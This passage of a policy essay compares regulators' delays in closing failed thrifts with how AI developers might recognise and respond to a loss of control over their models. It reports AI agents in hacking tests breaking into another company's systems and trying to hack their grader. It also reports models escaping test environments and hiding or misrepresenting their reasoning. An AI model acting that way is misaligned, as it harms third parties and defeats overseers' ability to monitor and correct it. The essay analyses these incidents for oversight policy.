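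The act ties the regulator's response to a bank's capital. As capital falls below the minimum, the bank faces limits on growth, dividends and new activities. If tangible equity falls to 2% of assets or less, regulators must normally take control within 90 days, although they can extend the deadline. This rule applies even if the bank is still solvent on its books, so closing it promptly can reduce the fund's loss. The rules took effect on 19 December 1992, too late to force the closures that Reischauer expected regulators to avoid earlier that year.

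The act also requires regulators to deal with a failed bank at the least cost to the insurance fund, though *Role of Relative Performance in Bank Closure Decisions* notes that it leaves them considerable freedom in deciding how. The requirement would make it harder to repeat the costly thrift sales of 1988. The legal scholar Kress criticizes it for obliging the FDIC to sell First Republic, which failed in 2023, to JPMorgan because JPMorgan made the cheapest offer, whatever other harm the merger might do.

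The evidence on whether the triggers worked is mixed. In *The Costs of Closing Failed Banks*, Kang, Lowery and Wardlaw (2015) used past closure decisions to estimate how much regulators disliked closing a bank, beyond the direct cost to the insurance fund. They found that regulators delayed because they wanted to defer costs, were reluctant to close the largest and smallest troubled banks, and responded to political influence. Wardlaw has said that these problems occurred in an earlier wave of failures but were gone by 2008 to 2012.

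In *When time is not on our side*, Cole and White (2017) compare the FDIC's closures of 433 banks between 2007 and 2014 with an alternative in which regulators acted sooner. Delay may have cost as much as $18.5 billion, or 37% of the closures' expected cost of $49.8 billion.

Cole and White's 37% is still a smaller share than the 52% implied by the Congressional Budget Office's estimate for the thrift crisis. The two studies use different methods, though, and the 37% is an upper figure. Any improvement could also be partly due to the FDIC's staff and its access to cash. But the comparison somewhat supports the view that the triggers reduced the cost of delay without removing it.

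Cole and White want regulators to make banks write down bad loans earlier, and the example thrift shows why. Suppose it has $100 million of deposits and carries its loans at $103 million, although a buyer would pay only $80 million. Its reported capital is almost 3% of assets, so the rule does not yet require a takeover. The deadline starts only after somebody recognises at least $1 million of the loss, and the thrift's managers usually make the first estimate.

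## What the pattern suggests about recognising AI control failures

Developers of advanced AI may soon face a choice like the Bank Board's. A developer has an AI control failure when it can no longer rely on its safeguards to keep a model it runs within set limits. The developer usually sees the evidence first. If admitting the failure means stopping valuable work, the four premises imply that the developer will be slow to admit it.

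A partial failure became public in the summer of 2026. OpenAI was testing how well an unreleased model could hack when the AI agents in the test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Dario Amodei, who runs OpenAI's rival Anthropic, wrote that September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that the agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program that graded them. Nobody was hurt, and the economic damage was minimal.

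Other developers had similar trouble. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) lists escapes from test environments at Anthropic and Meta. It also reports that the UK's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models during hacking tests. In one, a model tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project.

### Who decides that the safeguards have failed

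Each developer judges its own models. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the safeguards and makes recommendations, but the company's leadership makes the final decision. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decide, then inform the board and a separate trust that helps choose the directors. The decision needs approval from the board and the trust only if the case for going ahead relies heavily on comparing Anthropic's risks with those its rivals already create.

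Anthropic must commission an outside review only when a risk report covers a model that can automate AI research and the public version omits information needed to judge the risk. The trust can ask for a review at other times.

So the first premise holds about as well as it did for the Bank Board. But neither company's framework has a formal finding of "control failure". The main thresholds describe what a model can do, and a very capable model may still be under control. When OpenAI announced that its Astra model had reached the "Critical" level for hacking, it admitted that Astra could be dangerous, but not that the company had lost control of it. Deciding that safeguards no longer work takes more judgement than calculating a thrift's net worth.

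Even the capability thresholds can be hard to define. One of Anthropic's applies when AI dramatically accelerates AI research, which the company tests partly by asking whether the pace of progress has doubled. In the policy's example, a normal year brings a ninefold gain, so doubling the pace means an 81-fold gain, or two years' progress in one. Suppose that progress would have slowed to threefold a year without AI tools, but the tools keep it at ninefold. AI has doubled the pace compared with what it would have been otherwise, but since July 2026 this no longer counts as crossing the threshold.

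Anthropic's reason, that a steady pace is not a sign of runaway acceleration, is sensible. It also concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize." But it revised the definition in April and July 2026, shortly before Amodei wrote that AI had started to speed up its own development, including at Anthropic. In revising its own definition, Anthropic was in a similar position to the Bank Board, which wrote the rules that decided when a thrift had failed.

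### What a finding obliges a developer to do

Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model at the High level needs adequate safeguards before release. A model at the Critical level also needs them during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, as revised in September 2025, calls for a review of the safety case before the company releases a model at a critical level.

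Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) included a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. Anthropic has promised less since February 2026, when it made its commitments to delay depend on what its rivals do.

| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and clearly no rival is close | Delay development and release until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
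| All rivals with such models can make a strong safety case | Delay until its own protection is at least as good as theirs |
| A rival adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could afford | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

The table does not cover a close race in which at least one rival has weak safeguards, which may be the most likely case. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other situations, but it has not promised to.

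The law mostly requires developers to report incidents. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, gives large developers 15 days to tell the state about a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The definition covers a loss of control that causes death or injury. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. An incident like the one at Hugging Face, where nobody was hurt, would therefore take some judgement to classify. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents without undue delay, and the European Commission can require them to restrict or withdraw a model.

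The second premise is therefore weaker for AI developers than it appears. A developer can admit a serious problem, add safeguards and carry on. This could make developers more honest, because they have less to lose by announcing a danger if they don't have to stop when they find one. Anthropic's current policy requires it to say when its models pose significant risks, even if rivals' models are just as risky. But an honest admission may not lead to much action.

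### Rules that changed as models approached them

On 14 May 2025, Anthropic loosened a security rule in ASL-3, its third safety level. The rule had required the company to protect its models from theft, except by highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. The change extended the exception to all sophisticated insiders. Eight days later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model under ASL-3.

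Anthropic argued that the main danger at this level came from large numbers of users getting past a model's safeguards, and that the few employees able to steal a model added little risk. The argument may well be right, but its timing is what one would expect from a company that found its own standard hard to meet.

The bigger change came in February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause. According to Semafor, one executive said it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments" while competitors were "blazing ahead." Firstpost reports that the company also blamed a lack of effective regulation. According to Anthropic's policy, if careful developers stopped while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

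GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* points out that Anthropic did not lower any of its existing protections. Anthropic also added regular risk reports and wrote that the situation it feared had not yet arisen. So it gave up the promise because of the burden that keeping it might later impose, before it had admitted any failure that would have forced a pause. This closely fits the third premise.

OpenAI had already made a similar reservation in April 2025, when it said it might change its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable protections, according to *OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025). In August 2026 it began rewriting its framework because its models were reaching the thresholds, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI was adding monitoring in that rewrite, so a rule that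 changes near a threshold does not always become weaker.

### What a response would cost

The main thing a developer loses by pausing is often its position relative to rivals. Suppose a company is two months ahead of its closest rival. A two-week pause cuts the lead to about six weeks, and six months of retraining puts the company four months behind. If every rival stops for equally long, the company keeps its two-month lead.

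Rivals can also take a careful company's customers. Anthropic refused some military uses of its model Claude on safety grounds, and the Defense Department cut its use of Claude. Within hours, OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks (Axios, *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows*, 2026).

Money matters too. Karpf (2026) noted in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public after only two consecutive profitable quarters, and was telling investors that its potential market was worth $30 trillion. A long pause would be hard to reconcile with what it was telling them. But unlike FSLIC, Anthropic was solvent, and it could have stopped a training run the same day. The third premise therefore holds only in a weaker form, in which the company can afford the response but does not want to bear the cost alone.

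Smaller responses are less disruptive. OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident. Its new monitoring adds about 20% to its computing needs, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. If that applied to the whole of a 70-day training run, the run would take 84 days, the same delay as a two-week pause. OpenAI has said its pause put it at a competitive disadvantage, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary, but the summary gives no figure.

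### Who pays if the developer keeps quiet

Amodei worries that by some point in 2027 a group of agents as badly behaved as OpenAI's, but more capable, could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. A company cannot lose more than it is worth, so other people would pay for much of a disaster on that scale. The owners of an insolvent thrift were in a similar position.

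But silence is riskier for an AI company than it was for the Bank Board. An AI company's customers, unlike insured savers, have no federal guarantee, and they can switch to a rival. If a model breaks into another company's systems, the victim may discover it. Staff also talk to reporters, and some resign in public. An AI researcher told Fortune (2026) that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are."

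Admitting a problem can also harm a developer. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) describes OpenAI and Anthropic as trying to convince investors that their businesses are sound while assuring governments that their models are safe. A lawyer quoted by ZURB warned that a specific safety promise can lead to a deceptive-marketing claim if the company breaks it, which gives developers a reason to keep their plans vague. Guidelight AI Standards graded five developers on their published plans for containing an escaped model, and the highest score, OpenAI's, was only 3 out of 5.

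### Two readings of 2026

The pessimistic reading is that developers will define failure narrowly or find the evidence inconclusive. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report of 24 November based on more than two dozen sources, is the best support for this reading. Mills reports that many employees at both companies no longer believe their strongest internal models can be safely released. The sources said these models were difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Some thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted to stop training new models.

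If that description is accurate, some staff think a control failure has already happened, or nearly has, though neither company has formally said so. Employees with direct knowledge told Axios they feared executives would put profit before safety. But the sources are anonymous, and worried people may be more willing to talk. And a model that escapes its limits in a test may still be under control in ordinary use, where it has different tools and more monitoring.

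The companies did not dispute that the problem was serious. An OpenAI spokesperson said its new safety requirements could slow releases. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that Anthropic might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company. The spokesperson said it had already delayed a model's training in order to improve security.

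The evidence may also really be inconclusive. Mills's sources said that the most advanced models sometimes hid their reasoning or gave a misleading account of it. A developer can then doubt any test result, good or bad. That doubt favours delaying action if the developer keeps going until someone proves there is a failure, but it favours stopping if the developer has to prove that the model is safe.

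OpenAI did act before it had proof. In August it tightened security around Astra because it could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical level, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The following month, Beaumont (2026) reported in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* that OpenAI was also holding back the next version. The table shows the order of events.

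| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| After the July incident | Paused some frontier training for two weeks |
| 10 August | Had announced by this date that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra |
| 18 August | Said it was rewriting its framework and adding monitoring |
| 28 August | Restarted a large training run for future versions of Astra |
| 1 September | Declared Astra Critical and its safeguards good enough for release |
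| 28 September | Delayed GPT-6.1 Astra because it "didn't quite meet the bar" |

A company that simply hides bad news would be unlikely to take these steps. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic also announced, within about a week of each other, that their models had broken out of test environments, and that both paused some evaluations. FSLIC rarely took comparable steps before it had to.

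But OpenAI made its formal finding about Astra on the same day that it announced a way to manage the danger. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes tests designed to tempt a model into attacking the systems around it. Without its normal safeguards, the older GPT-5.6 Sol attempted an attack in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. Astra also refused 91.5% of disguised hacking requests, compared with 59% for the older model. These are real improvements, although test results are weaker evidence if a model can recognise tests. The case shows that OpenAI will announce a danger it believes it can manage, but it is not evidence of what OpenAI would do about a danger it could not manage.

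Anthropic's record is also mixed. During OpenAI's pauses in August, Anthropic said it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page risk report (Axios, *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026). It later postponed training its next model from November to January. Amodei said that no incident, or credible concern about one, had prompted the delay (Stanton, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, 2026). A voluntary delay with no failure to admit is real restraint, but it doesn't show whether the company would admit a failure.

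Both companies have inexpensive ways to respond partially, which FSLIC lacked. They can limit a model's internet access, reserve its most dangerous abilities for trusted testers, or cancel a release. FSLIC mainly used promises in place of cash, and these often raised the final cost.

A partial response can also become a form of forbearance. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic used "Model 2" heavily for coding, data generation and other internal work, and had no plans to release it. Anthropic described it as one of many experimental models it never meant to sell, so this is not evidence of a hidden failure. But a company with a model it could not control might also withhold it from sale while using it internally. It would give up the sales and keep most of the research benefit, but the danger inside the company would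 remain.

### Where the comparison breaks down

GAO could tell from FSLIC's accounts that it was insolvent, but nobody can draw up a balance sheet for a control failure. The UK institute's count of 19 unsanctioned actions is useful, but it doesn't measure how serious the failure is, since a model with one such action could be more dangerous than a model with fifty. There is also no buyer whose offer would reveal the loss, as there was when the Bank Board sold a thrift.

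Thrift auditors had to watch for managers who hid bad loans, but evaluators of AI may also have to watch for deception by the models they are assessing. Anthropic's policy warns that advanced models might do much of the research behind a risk assessment and might be able to manipulate the results. An outside evaluator would then need a way to check the evidence without relying on the same models.

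AI developers also face a different kind of shortage. When the Resolution Trust Corporation ran out of money, Congress could give it more. Money can pay for monitoring and security staff, but it cannot restore a developer's lead or the months it needs to understand a model. A government can have a similar effect by making all the rivals under its authority wait, but it needs other governments' agreement to make foreign rivals wait too.

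Delay in recognising an AI control failure may also do damage that money cannot repair. Waiting made the thrift crisis much more expensive, but the government still paid the savers. Anthropic's policy addresses sabotage that would irreversibly raise the chance of a catastrophe. If such sabotage is a realistic danger, comparing the average cost of acting now with that of acting later, as the thrift studies did, understates the case for acting early.

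### Which remedies carry over

An independent auditor is probably the easiest remedy to apply to AI. In September 2026 Amodei proposed that outside evaluators work inside every leading developer, with access similar to an employee's. He compared them to the supervisors who work inside some banks. They would report incidents and check whether the company kept its safety commitments. Anthropic promised to bring in such evaluators without waiting for its rivals, and by November it had begun.

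Access alone is not enough, since the Bank Board's examiners could also see a thrift's books. An evaluator who works at a company by invitation is less secure than GAO, which answered to Congress. Amodei's November proposals would make access compulsory at all frontier developers and require tests by the government or organisations it licenses. Even then, evaluators would face the problem GAO had in 1987, when its finding did not produce the money to act on it.

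The nearest equivalent to promising money in advance is an agreement that rivals will wait too. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes a law that would bar a much more capable model from helping to build its successors until a waiting period had passed, perhaps 60 to 90 days. Anthropic already waits 14 days on its own before letting a new model do such research. A legal wait four to six times as long might reduce its lead by less, because its rivals would have to wait as well.

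A waiting period also avoids part of the measurement problem. AI safety has no measure like the capital ratio that triggers action under the 1991 banking law, but a wait can start when training ends, before anyone has agreed that something is wrong. Someone would still have to decide whether a model was "significantly" more capable, and a developer could argue that it was not. A fixed wait might also end before the developer understood the problem.

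A trigger is weak when the company bound by it can repeal it, as Anthropic could with its old pause commitment. Banks had no such power over the 1991 law, which Congress imposed on them. Amodei makes a similar point about his own industry, writing that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution."

Amodei also has an interest in the outcome. Karpf points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed to slow it, and a common speed limit could protect the leader. That is a good reason not to let Anthropic write the rules, but it does not make slowing down together a bad idea. Mowshowitz (2026) objects instead, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, that even Anthropic's best practices are "woefully inadequate."

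Amodei and Mowshowitz agree that developers should remain liable for the harm they cause even if they follow a new safety law. Liability makes it more expensive to stay silent about a failure, which weakens the fourth premise. It works less well for the largest disasters, which could cost more than the company has. It might also discourage disclosure if an early report becomes evidence in court, so a law would need to treat developers who report promptly more leniently than those who conceal failures.

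### When a government could block a model

Regulators could close a failed thrift against its owners' wishes, but the US government's power over a dangerous AI model is still in dispute. Anthropic has supported more than one version of that power.

In October 2026 Politico obtained a confidential bill that Anthropic had drafted for Congress. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) reports that the bill would let the government block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion of damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026) reports that the danger would also have to be imminent. Critics accused the company of deciding how many casualties were acceptable.

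There is a case for a high bar. *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026) reports that in June the Trump administration asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 and approved access customer by customer. In *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (Axios, 2026), investors and executives complained about case-by-case decisions and said they wanted clear rules. An official with wide discretion could favour some companies, or leave a dangerous model alone because its developer had friends in government. Jim Wright's intervention for Texas thrifts is a reminder that discretion can also protect weak institutions.

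Requiring imminent danger is a problem because control may fail gradually. A developer could lose the ability to check what its models are doing, months before anyone could point to a likely disaster. The Bank Board had a similar problem when it waited for thrifts to become insolvent under its own lenient rules.

In his November essay Amodei set a lower bar. He thought the government should be able to block a model's release, and also its training and use inside a company, if these posed an "unacceptable risk to the public." He wanted a well-defined process to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. This version would cover a dangerous model that its developer never released, but officials and courts would largely have to decide what "unacceptable" means.

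According to *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026), Amodei's proposals were poorly received outside Anthropic. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027 and have promised to make AI a priority. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that he expected the administration to veto any regulation they passed, and that enough Republicans might vote to override a veto but probably would not.
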